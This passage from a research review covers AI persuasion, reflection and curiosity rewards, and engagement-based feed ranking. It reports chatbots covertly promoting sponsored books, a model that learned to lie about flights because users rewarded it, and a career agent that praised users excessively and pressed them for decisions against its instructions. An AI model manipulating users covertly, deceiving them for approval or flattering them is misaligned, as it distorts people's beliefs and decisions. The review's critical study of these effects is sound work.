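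The researchers asked participants afterwards how manipulative the assistant had seemed, but the first version of their paper doesn't report the answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did report whether people noticed the persuasion. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Depending on the group, it listed those books first or had the chatbot promote them.

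| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

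The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Low scores came mostly from people who noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% of those who talked to the secretive one. People who noticed bias could usually say which books the chatbot had promoted. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

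A neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first led users to choose them only slightly more often than the search page did, so the effect came from the instruction to persuade rather than from chat itself. Outright false claims played a small part. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The day trader's coach did something similar when it asked about free mornings and never mentioned losses.

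The stakes were low because all the books came from lists of readers' favourites, and someone with no particular title in mind lost little by taking a sponsored one. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had used the persuasive chatbot did so no more often than the rest. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% more of them took the money. People deciding whether to leave a job would probably have firmer views and be harder to persuade, but they would also have much more to lose.

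### Rewards that name no belief

The prosecutor, the political chatbots, the hidden advisers and the bookseller all pushed everyone towards a verdict, policy, opinion or book that someone had chosen. A reward for reflection or curiosity doesn't specify a conclusion or choice, so the sizes of those effects don't carry over, and there is no reason to expect it to move users 10 points in any one direction.

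Assistants rewarded for encouraging reflection or curiosity might also use falsehoods, because a model can learn to lie without being trained to promote a particular belief. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had no target belief either, but it lied about flights because users rewarded the lie and nothing else in the reward counted against it. Rewarding a tutor for follow-up questions would likewise encourage lying if children asked more about invented facts than real ones.

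When a reward doesn't specify a belief to promote, the user's existing views may determine which way the model pushes. Users tend to approve of responses that match what they already think, so a model trained on approval encourages impulsive users and agrees with angry ones. A reward for reflection could push users in either direction. The coach made the trader more confident, but a coach trained with the same reward might talk users out of good plans if they write most when they are worried.

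That makes the effect hard to see in an average. If a coach makes half its users too confident and the other half too timid, the average belief shift could be zero. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, individual shifts had a standard deviation of roughly 22 points both with and without a hidden aim. Some of that variation comes from people moving a slider imprecisely. But a developer would still have to separate the influence of a reflection reward from such variation, by comparing similar users who did and didn't get the trained assistant.

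The penalties that restrained the prosecutor would probably not restrain the coach either. The list of acceptable tactics in Wei and colleagues' experiment includes "Reflective Thinking", which means helping people consider their own reasons by showing curiosity or asking questions. A judge working from that list would accept every question the coach asked. The text of a conversation is also a poor guide to its effects. When Shen and colleagues ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on their conversations, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

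None of these studies trained a model to produce reflection or curiosity and then measured what people believed. A first test could keep the Old Bailey set-up but reward the prosecutor for the number of considerations the juror writes down, while still recording the juror's belief and the invented evidence. If the amount of invented evidence still increased, a target belief wouldn't be needed to explain the increase.

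## What prompts to reflect do to beliefs and decisions

Most experiments on reflection use tools with a fixed design or a written prompt, so they show the effects of asking people to think before an AI is trained to find the questions that score best. Several of these tools improved people's judgment. Others made people think more or feel more involved, but no one checked whether their beliefs became more accurate.

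### Slowing people down

Some of the clearest evidence of benefit comes from cognitive forcing functions, such as an enforced pause before the AI's suggestion appears. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with forcing functions than when the software immediately showed the suggestion and an explanation. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from these errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

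*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations phrased as statements with explanations phrased as questions. Its 204 participants judged whether the reason given for a divisive social claim supported it, and they spotted more bad arguments when the AI asked questions. But the questions sent people in a useful direction because the AI in this experiment was always right, and the day trader's coach may not be.

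In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried out AI as a provocateur on the office task of drawing up a shortlist from a spreadsheet. The AI suggested factors for ranking the entries. Some of the 24 participants also saw a critique of up to two sentences beside each suggestion, pointing out its risks, biases or limitations. The critiques led people to question both the suggestions and their own thinking. How people received them depended partly on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, and whether a critique gave them something to act on. The researchers mainly wanted to understand people's experience, and they discuss how hard it is to measure what the critiques achieved. A critique makes a claim that the user can check, which a question may not.

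In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) compared six ways of making a chatbot less convenient. Each of 24 people wrote eight short paragraphs on general topics: six with an inconvenient chatbot, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without a chatbot. One design blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once. Another required prompts of at least 20 words. A third, Elenchus, answered only with Socratic questions.

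All six designs made people feel that the paragraph was more their own than the ordinary chatbot did, but they also took more time and effort. Elenchus increased ownership and memory the most. On a five-point scale of ownership, people averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.25 with Elenchus. When they later tried to reproduce what they had written, they scored 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.78 with Elenchus. Writing without a chatbot led to higher scores on both measures, 4.71 and 0.88, and took less time on average than any of the six designs.

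Some participants liked being questioned. One said the questions gave directions for thinking, while another, who already knew what to argue, wanted supporting information and found the questions frustrating. One person got past the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters. Chen and Gero didn't measure what people believed or how good the paragraphs were. People remember an argument better if they had to write it themselves, even if the argument is bad.

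### Ten days later

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, measured how accurately people judged news claims and tested them again after the AI help was removed. In the guided version of Althea, an AI system for checking news claims, people choose how to investigate a claim, for example by looking into the source or reading the arguments on both sides, and revise their judgement as evidence comes in. Another version gives them a verdict with its sources. The researchers compared these versions with two groups who had no AI help, one that checked claims however they liked and one that read unrelated news. The study included 961 Americans.

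| Group | Correct straight afterwards | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Given a verdict by Althea | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Guidance helped a great deal at the time, but no more than a verdict did. Ten days later, neither group judged new claims any better than people who had only read unrelated news. People in the guided version used an average of 4.0 of the five checking strategies, compared with 3.1 for people given a verdict, but the extra checking didn't make them more accurate. A developer who scored visible effort would still have ranked the guided version higher.

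The group that searched for themselves did best on new claims, but the researchers recruited that group separately. Only 45.8% of its members came back for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and more capable or motivated people may have been more likely to return. The group had also practised under the same conditions as the test, without help. Despite doing best, they rated the second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other batch of participants rated theirs at least 4.4.

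Churina and colleagues sometimes say the guided version withholds a verdict and once say it gives one after the evidence, so it may not be a clean test of letting people reach their own conclusions.

### A career coach against a form

Reflection tools often deal with decisions that, unlike factual claims, have no answer key. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* describes and further investigates a randomised trial that Serena Soh and colleagues ran on one such decision, the choice of a career. Young adults spent four days choosing a career goal, picking an obstacle and a strategy against it, planning three steps, and imagining their future selves. Some did this by talking to an agent built on GPT-4o, while the rest answered nearly identical questions on a plain journaling form.

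Soh and colleagues ran the trial first with 165 students and then with a national sample of 277 people, of whom 224 finished. According to daily surveys, the programme seemed to work in both formats. In the national sample, though, people who used the agent ended up slightly less settled than those who used the form.

| Outcome | Agent compared with form (standardised coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Exploring options in depth | −0.08 |
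| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making a career commitment | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

These coefficients are all small, and 0 would mean no difference. The programme aimed to help people explore careers and commit to one, and by that standard the agent did slightly worse on commitment than a form that costs almost nothing to run. It's unclear whether its users were worse off, because someone with a badly chosen plan ought to have more doubts about it, and nobody could tell from the trial who had chosen badly.

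Soh and colleagues suggested that people feel more in charge of their reflections when they write alone. Subigya Nepal, Soh and others then looked for the cause in the conversations between the agent and 185 participants. They coded all 17,930 turns for what the agent did and how firmly people stated their plans. Two people independently coded a sample of 200 turns, and language models that had matched the human codes well enough coded the rest.

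The agent mostly obeyed instructions that are easy to check. In the larger run, the prompt limited replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies stayed within that limit. The prompt also included an instruction not to be overly agreeable, yet the agent praised people in 51.7% of its turns. Much of this praise was a brief opener like "Great", but about a third of all turns contained more substantial praise. The agent praised people about half the time whether they were exploring an option, describing a bad day or typing a few words.

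The prompt also asked for gently challenging questions, but only 1.2% of turns contained a challenge, and 55% of participants never got one. In the student run, where the prompt hadn't asked for challenges, the rate was 1.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because the human coders agreed less about challenges than about anything else, but challenges were clearly rare.

### The demand to decide

Nepal and colleagues found no link between praise and any outcome. People who received more praise reported more career doubt afterwards, but they had also been more doubtful at the start, and the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for that. Some people received praise in 24% of turns and others in 73%, so the study had a reasonable chance of detecting a harmful effect. However, everyone received some praise, so the data can't show how people would have fared with none. The coding also couldn't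 identify agreement with a bad plan, which might do more harm than a compliment.

Asking again for a decision was associated with weaker commitments. The script required the agent to get decisions, and in the larger run the agent asked for about ten per participant. When people replied that they didn't know or wanted to combine two options, it almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then produced a commitment. These commitments averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with about 4.3 for others. The form asked for the same decisions once and accepted whatever people wrote.

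Participants whom the agent pressed more often finished with more doubt (standardised coefficient 0.25, adjusted for initial doubt, age and gender). This was the only one of 32 such tests that remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The sample was 107 people, and the coefficient fell to 0.13 when the researchers excluded the planning day, which had the most demands. The student run showed an association in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers also predicted that people under more pressure would keep more careers open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but the results supported neither prediction.

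The agent didn't press people at random. Indecisive people gave it more reasons to ask again and might have ended up doubtful anyway. Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best explanation their data support, but not a proven cause. They suggest asking for each decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer.

The transcripts alone would have suggested better results. Over a typical session, the average certainty of people's statements rose from 4.11 in the first turn to 4.32 in the last. People worded the decisions that the agent had demanded about as firmly as those they volunteered. Agent users and form users each wrote roughly 1,400 words. A judge model that rewarded growing certainty would have given these conversations a good score, and one that counted words would have scored the agent and the form about the same.

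### How questions change beliefs without asserting anything

The career agent mostly asked questions and repeated people's own words back to them. Older psychology experiments show several ways that questions can change people's beliefs, even if the questioner never makes a claim.

A question can *presuppose* something, which people must either accept or object to when they answer. For *Leading questions and the eyewitness report* (1975), Elizabeth Loftus showed 150 students a short film of a car journey that ended in an accident. She asked some of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although the film contained no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of those whose question hadn't mentioned one. Many later experiments have also found that misleading details can distort memory. If the coach asks the trader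 what makes her good at trading, the question presupposes that she is good at it, and she can't check that against her memory as easily as the students could check for a barn.

Questions can also influence people through what they leave out. In *Self-perceptions following social interaction*, Fazio, Effrein and Falender (1981) asked some students questions that invited outgoing answers, such as what they would do to liven up a party, and asked others questions that invited shy answers. The students who had given outgoing answers later described themselves as more extraverted and behaved more sociably towards a stranger. Nobody had to say anything false, because most people have enjoyed some parties and dreaded others. The questions determined which true memories the students had in mind when they judged themselves. The trader's coach selects among her memories in much the same way. This is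 only one experiment, though, and a student's view of how outgoing they are may be easier to shift than a plan to resign.

People can also be persuaded by arguments they come up with themselves. Janis and King had students take turns giving a short talk in favour of an assigned position while others listened (*The influence of role playing on opinion change*, 1954). On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did. In a follow-up two years later, students who improvised a talk changed their minds more than students who read one aloud. Psychologists call this *self-persuasion*, and it's closely related to the "saying is believing" effect that Park and colleagues used in designing their chatbot.

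Part of this research has failed to replicate. A popular explanation is that people feel uncomfortable after freely arguing for something they don't believe, and change their minds to reduce the discomfort. If so, people who choose to write an essay against their own view should change more than people who feel they have no choice. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference. But people who freely wrote such an essay ended up closer to its position than people who wrote about something neutral. So arguing for a view seems to shift opinions, even if the traditional explanation is wrong.

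People's attitudes can also become more extreme when they just think about something. Sadler and Tesser (1973) had people listen to a partner who came across as either pleasant or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the pleasant one more and the unpleasant one less, although they had learned nothing further about either. Tesser called such changes *self-generated*.

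Tesser and Leone (1977) found that thinking about a subject made people's opinions more extreme, especially if they already knew something about it, as men did about football tackles and women did about fashions. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone (2011) found that this effect can reverse when people have a long time to think, apparently because they run short of thoughts they feel confident about.

Some arithmetic shows how this could affect the trader. Suppose she gives her plan a 0.3 chance of working, which is odds of 3 to 7, and will resign if that reaches 0.5. The coach asks what draws her to trading, and each attraction she writes down makes the odds feel half as high again. After three of them, the odds are

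(3/7) × 1.5³ ≈ 1.45

which is a probability of 0.59, so she resigns. But she already knew all three things when she put the chance at 0.3, and a perfect reasoner wouldn't count them twice. If the coach had instead drawn out three worries of the same strength, she would have ended at about 0.11. The plan's real chance of working is the same in both cases.

Asking people how something would work, instead of why they favour it, may not avoid this problem. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reported that people took more moderate positions on policies after trying to explain step by step how the policies worked. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) could not reproduce this in three attempts with about a thousand people. Trying to explain the policies made people realise that they understood them less well than they had thought, but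 their positions stayed as extreme as before. The replications also confirmed an older finding that people hold a view more strongly after giving reasons for it. A reflection coach that asks the natural question "Why do you want this?" may therefore strengthen the user's existing preference.

### People like the chatbot that agrees

A coach could try to correct for this by arguing with its users. Hall and Hart (2026) tested that in *Does AI encourage lax thinking* (Computers in Human Behavior). They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots, according to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a post on the Korean blog Prism Agenda. One chatbot affirmed the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

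People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more, felt more drawn to it and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts in more depth and felt that they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one. Lee doesn't say how large these differences were.

As Lee points out, Hall and Hart measured signs of engagement, not whether people made better decisions. Each person had one conversation about one kind of problem. How much people feel they have learned is also a doubtful measure, as Buçinca and colleagues' second exercise experiment showed.

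Other evidence points to the same preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Many people seem to know roughly what they're choosing. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

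In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for checking the information could make them more sceptical.

The preference for agreement matters because some people act on these conversations. In a South Korean government survey that Lee cites, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as resigning or ending a relationship, on its advice. The survey can't show how many of them had already made up their minds and were looking for approval.

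Developers can make a chatbot less agreeable, at least in some settings. Lee describes tests of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with deluded users. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced affirmations of the delusions by 73.8%. The career agent had a similar instruction but still praised people in half its turns. Perhaps a model can recognise a clinical delusion more easily than an ordinary plan that needs more scrutiny.

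Rewarding an assistant for challenging people can also cause problems. A reward based on the length and depth of people's replies would probably favour Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot, while one based on ratings would favour the affirming chatbot. If the trader had sensibly decided to keep her job, a coach rewarded for making her write more could score well by challenging that decision until she doubted it. Slachmuijlder's *Designed to Agree* describes a study by Hruschka and Appel in which chatbots that constructively challenged people reduced polarisation. Less polarisation may be good for public debate, but when one side of a dispute has the facts right, a more moderate opinion can be less accurate.

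### Does more reflection mean truer beliefs?

More reflection can make beliefs more accurate when people have the facts they need and something directs them to the right ones. In Danry and colleagues' study, participants could see the whole argument, and the AI's questions helped them examine it. In the food experiment, having to think first gave people a chance to use what they knew before a wrong suggestion could influence them.

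The trader, by contrast, can't learn how an index fund did during her three good months by reflecting on them. She has to look it up, and her coach has no incentive to suggest that. But looking things up can also mislead people. Churina and colleagues cite research in which asking people to search online about a false claim could make them more likely to believe it.

People can also think more in different ways. In *Reflection Before Action*, 40 people wrote about a big decision, such as whether to have children or move abroad, and the researchers scored both the range of things they considered and how far they developed each one. One person touched on many aspects superficially, while another explored a single aspect in depth. Either could have reached the better decision, since neither score measures whether a consideration is true or important. The researchers meant the scores to show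 people their own patterns of thought, not to grade them, so a developer who used the scores as a reward would be using them for a different purpose.

When a decision has no correct answer, new doubts about it are hard to interpret. If the trader finishes a session less sure that she wants to work for herself, she may have noticed something about her own values, or she may just be tired of the coach's repeated questions. The length of her answers won't show which. It would be more informative to ask her again a few weeks later, without the coach, and to include the questions the coach had avoided.

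## When curiosity is the target, and what recommender studies show

A curious user might look up facts that reflection can't supply, such as how an index fund did during the would-be day trader's three good months. But according to the best-known theory of curiosity, withholding facts can also produce it. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know or understand. The theory is meant to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it so often disappoints.

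The gap only has to be one that the person perceives, so an invented secret can open it as well as a real one.

### Half sure and wanting to know

For Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, 19 students read 40 trivia questions, guessed each answer, and rated how curious they were and how confident they felt. They were least curious about answers they felt sure of, not very curious when they had no idea, and most curious when they were about half sure. The researchers fitted this curve, in which *P* is confidence from 0 to 1 and curiosity is in standard deviations from the person's own average:

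curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*)

It starts at −0.49 for someone with no idea, peaks at about 0.52 when *P* is 0.46, and falls to −0.88 for someone who is certain. The initial rise fits the theory's claim that a small "priming dose" of information makes people want more.

Curiosity may also help people learn. In a second experiment, 12 students returned after one to two weeks. Among the questions they had first got wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. The sample was tiny, and interesting questions may have more memorable answers, but the result gives designers of tutors reasonable grounds to want students to be curious.

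The curve also suggests a problem with rewarding curiosity, which is that the reward could favour casting doubt as well as teaching. An assistant can raise curiosity by teaching a beginner a little, or by making someone who is 90% sure of an answer doubt it. The experiment didn't test what happens when one person's confidence changes, but if the curve holds there too, lowering that person's confidence to 50% would raise curiosity by about 0.9 standard deviations, even if their answer was right. The reward could also discourage full explanations, because they leave the user with no gap to be curious about.

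The usual proxies for curiosity are clicks, follow-up questions and time spent, which all measure engagement inside the product. They go up when an explanation stops just before the useful part, and they can miss real curiosity. If the trader gets interested in index funds and closes the app to look up the funds' returns, the app records only that the trader left.

### Headlines that leave something out

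Online publishers have been optimising one of these proxies for years. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish news, defines clickbait as headlines and teasers that deliberately omit information to make readers curious enough to click. The American site Upworthy was famous for such headlines. One of its early successes was a video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which drew 17 million views under the new caption "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

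Upworthy routinely showed different visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 of these tests. They scored each headline for concreteness by averaging ratings of its words, with "tomato" rated very concrete and "idea" vague. Where all the headlines in a test were very concrete, their model predicts that 1.17% of viewers would click a vaguer one and 1.06% a more concrete one. Where all the headlines were very vague, it predicts that the more concrete one would get more clicks, from 0.91% of viewers compared with 0.86%.

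So a publisher who wants clicks should leave some information in the headline. Like Kang and colleagues' students, readers seem to respond best to a moderate amount of information, which may be why earlier experiments on curiosity headlines contradicted one another. But Upworthy's headlines were far more often too informative than too vague to get the most clicks. Extra concreteness was associated with fewer clicks in about half of the tests and with more clicks in only 9%. Editors chose the wordings, so vaguer headlines may have differed in other ways too, and Upworthy's visitors may have been unusually fond of this style.

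*The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) measured both clicks and what readers learned, which clicks alone don't reveal. In the experiment, 149 freelance writers summarised scientific studies on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate for the public. All of them worked from the same source material, but they earned bonuses for different results. Some could earn an extra $5 if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, some if a reader clicked to read more, and some if a reader expected the summary to be widely shared.

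Writers paid for clicks made no more factual errors than writers paid to inform, but they included a smaller amount of accurate information about the research. In its place they added material of their own, often about why the topic mattered to the reader. They were also less likely to mention who or what had been studied, and much more likely to use exclamation marks.

| | Writers paid to inform | Writers paid for clicks |
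|---|---|---|
| Readers who clicked to read more | 20% | 25% |
| Correct answers from the summary alone | 57% | about 51.5% |
| Correct answers after reading the source material | 82% | about the same |

These figures allow a rough calculation of whether the extra clicks made up for the thinner summaries. Average knowledge is

click rate × 0.82 + (1 − click rate) × score from the summary alone

which gives 62% for writers paid to inform and 59% for writers paid for clicks. To break even, the thinner summaries would have needed a click rate of about 34%. The measured loss in overall knowledge was of this size but only marginally significant, and it was slightly smaller when people had to answer from memory. A publisher looking only at clicks would have seen a success, with a quarter more readers clicking.

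The loss occurred among the three quarters of readers who didn't click. They were also somewhat more likely to mistake preliminary findings for official medical advice and to say they would change their behaviour, though these effects were clearly significant only when Serra-Garcia combined them into an index. Even among people who read summaries by writers paid to inform, at least half mistakenly believed that doctors officially recommended things like rocking beds or particular diets.

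Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5 write 360 summaries under similar instructions. It kept closer to the source material than the freelancers did. When told to attract clicks or shares, it too gave less information about the research, though the effects were smaller than the freelancers'. The model was only following instructions and had not been trained on readers' clicks. A fact-checker would have found little wrong with either set of summaries, because they harmed readers' knowledge mostly by leaving information out.

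### What Facebook wanted, measured and got

According to *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, clickbait worked so well by late 2016 that Facebook announced ranking changes to curb it. Just over a year later, the company tried to reward something better than clicks.

Mosseri (2018), as head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would favour posts from friends and family, and posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". To find them, it would predict which posts people would want to discuss in the comments, share and react to. Facebook also promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting, the crudest way to game this ranking.

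Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, based on internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

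Facebook internally measured "meaningful social interactions" with points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, whether it was comforting or insulting. The software then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other.

Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half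 negative to 80% negative because of the change.

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about one of his company's hits, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Facebook's points system counted this as a great deal of meaningful interaction.

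Later, the data scientists proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests suggested that this reduced false content, and Facebook removed the boost for civic and health information in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but, according to a colleague's memo, wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the score for meaningful social interactions, which Facebook had introduced to represent users' well-being, and a drop in it was now a reason to reject a change meant to protect users.

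This is good evidence that the proxy diverged from the goal, but much weaker evidence about how the ranking affected users' thinking. BuzzFeed and the political parties had their own interests in how Facebook ranked posts, and their complaints are about what they published. Hagey and Horwitz report no experiment that compared the beliefs of people who got the new ranking with those of people who didn't.

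### Asking people what they want

Facebook's surveys revealed a problem that its points had not shown, so a platform might do better to rank posts by what users say about them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) notes that surveys produce far less data than clicks and suggests using them as a check. A platform can reasonably keep relying on engagement if changes that raise it also raise satisfaction, but should rely on it less if satisfaction falls.

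Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5, and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. When Meta's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

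In this case, what people said and what they did both improved. But interest is another immediate reaction. The would-be trader might truthfully give five out of five to a video of a 22-year-old trader showing off a sports car, but her rating wouldn't show whether the video was honest, or whether she was glad a month later that she had seen it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop on industry practice, describes surveys about individual posts as one of the most promising options in the near term. It reports finding little public information on using surveys about users themselves to steer feeds toward long-term outcomes such as well-being.

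Users' stated preferences about political posts can differ from the preferences their engagement suggests. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the site's engagement-based ranking had picked for them and the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

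The researchers then worked out that a feed based on users' stated preferences would contain less anger and hostility, but might also contain more posts that agreed with the user. This problem is familiar in assistants, since users also tend to give high ratings to chatbots that agree with them.

### Do feeds change minds?

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to particular posts. To find out whether ranking has lasting effects, researchers have to change some people's feeds and later compare those people with others whose feeds they left alone.

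Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this on the most platforms. During and after the 2024 US election campaign, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned them to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage. Others added posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from credible sources.

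The extension built on work by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues. They had used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm in 2023 by assigning nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. In 2020, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users in several experiments. Naijia Liu and colleagues built a YouTube-like site where nearly 9,000 people chose real videos from balanced or slanted recommendations.

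| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or up | 10 days | Feelings towards the other party changed by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Stray and colleagues | Five kinds of constructive or informative content promoted | Up to 6 months | Gap between feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points; no effect on news knowledge |
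| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | Some opinions became more conservative after switching on, but not the reverse after switching off; no effect on feelings towards the parties |
| Meta experiments | Chronological order, no reshares, or fewer posts from like-minded sources | About 3 months | No effect on polarisation or other political attitudes; less news knowledge without reshares |
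| Naijia Liu and colleagues | Balanced or slanted video recommendations | Short viewing sessions | Little effect on policy opinions |

The results differ partly because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of post that people plausibly react to, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. In the Meta experiment on Facebook, the chronological feed showed people less uncivil content but more political content and posts from untrustworthy sources, so any effects on attitudes could have cancelled out.

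The studies also measured different outcomes. People who switched on X's algorithm appear to have become more conservative on particular issues without disliking Democrats more. Their views shifted on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about feelings towards the parties, they would have found no effect, as other studies did.

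The same experiment suggests a problem with studies that test a feed by turning part of it off. People who got X's algorithm started to follow conservative activists and kept following them after going back to a chronological feed. If an algorithm's influence persists in whom people follow and what they have come to think, removing the algorithm for a few weeks won't undo it. The Meta experiments mostly removed or reduced parts of a feed that people had used for years, so they can show that a chronological feed doesn't quickly reverse polarisation, but not that the ranking never contributed to it. Short sessions on an imitation of YouTube have the opposite limitation, because they leave out years of habit.

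The effects researchers have found are also small enough to miss. Stray and colleagues found that hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations on their overall index. They pooled five algorithms to detect this, and a single Meta experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. They note that the gap they reduced by 1.5 points has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. They therefore reversed two or three years of growth, but only for people who installed an extension and only on desktop computers.

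Ranking clearly changes what people see, since researchers can record the posts. The evidence that it also changes how people feel is fairly good, because Stray and colleagues ran a longer and larger experiment than Piccardi and colleagues and found much the same effect. But the effects are only a point or two out of 100.

The other claim is that ranking changes what people believe about the world, and the evidence for it is limited and mixed. The best evidence is the opinion shifts on X, but they come from one platform in one year. Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge, but only one of their five algorithms was meant to improve it, so the pooled result is a weak test. Reshares on Facebook spread a good deal of misinformation, but they also spread news, and people knew less about current events when the Meta experiment removed reshares from their feeds.

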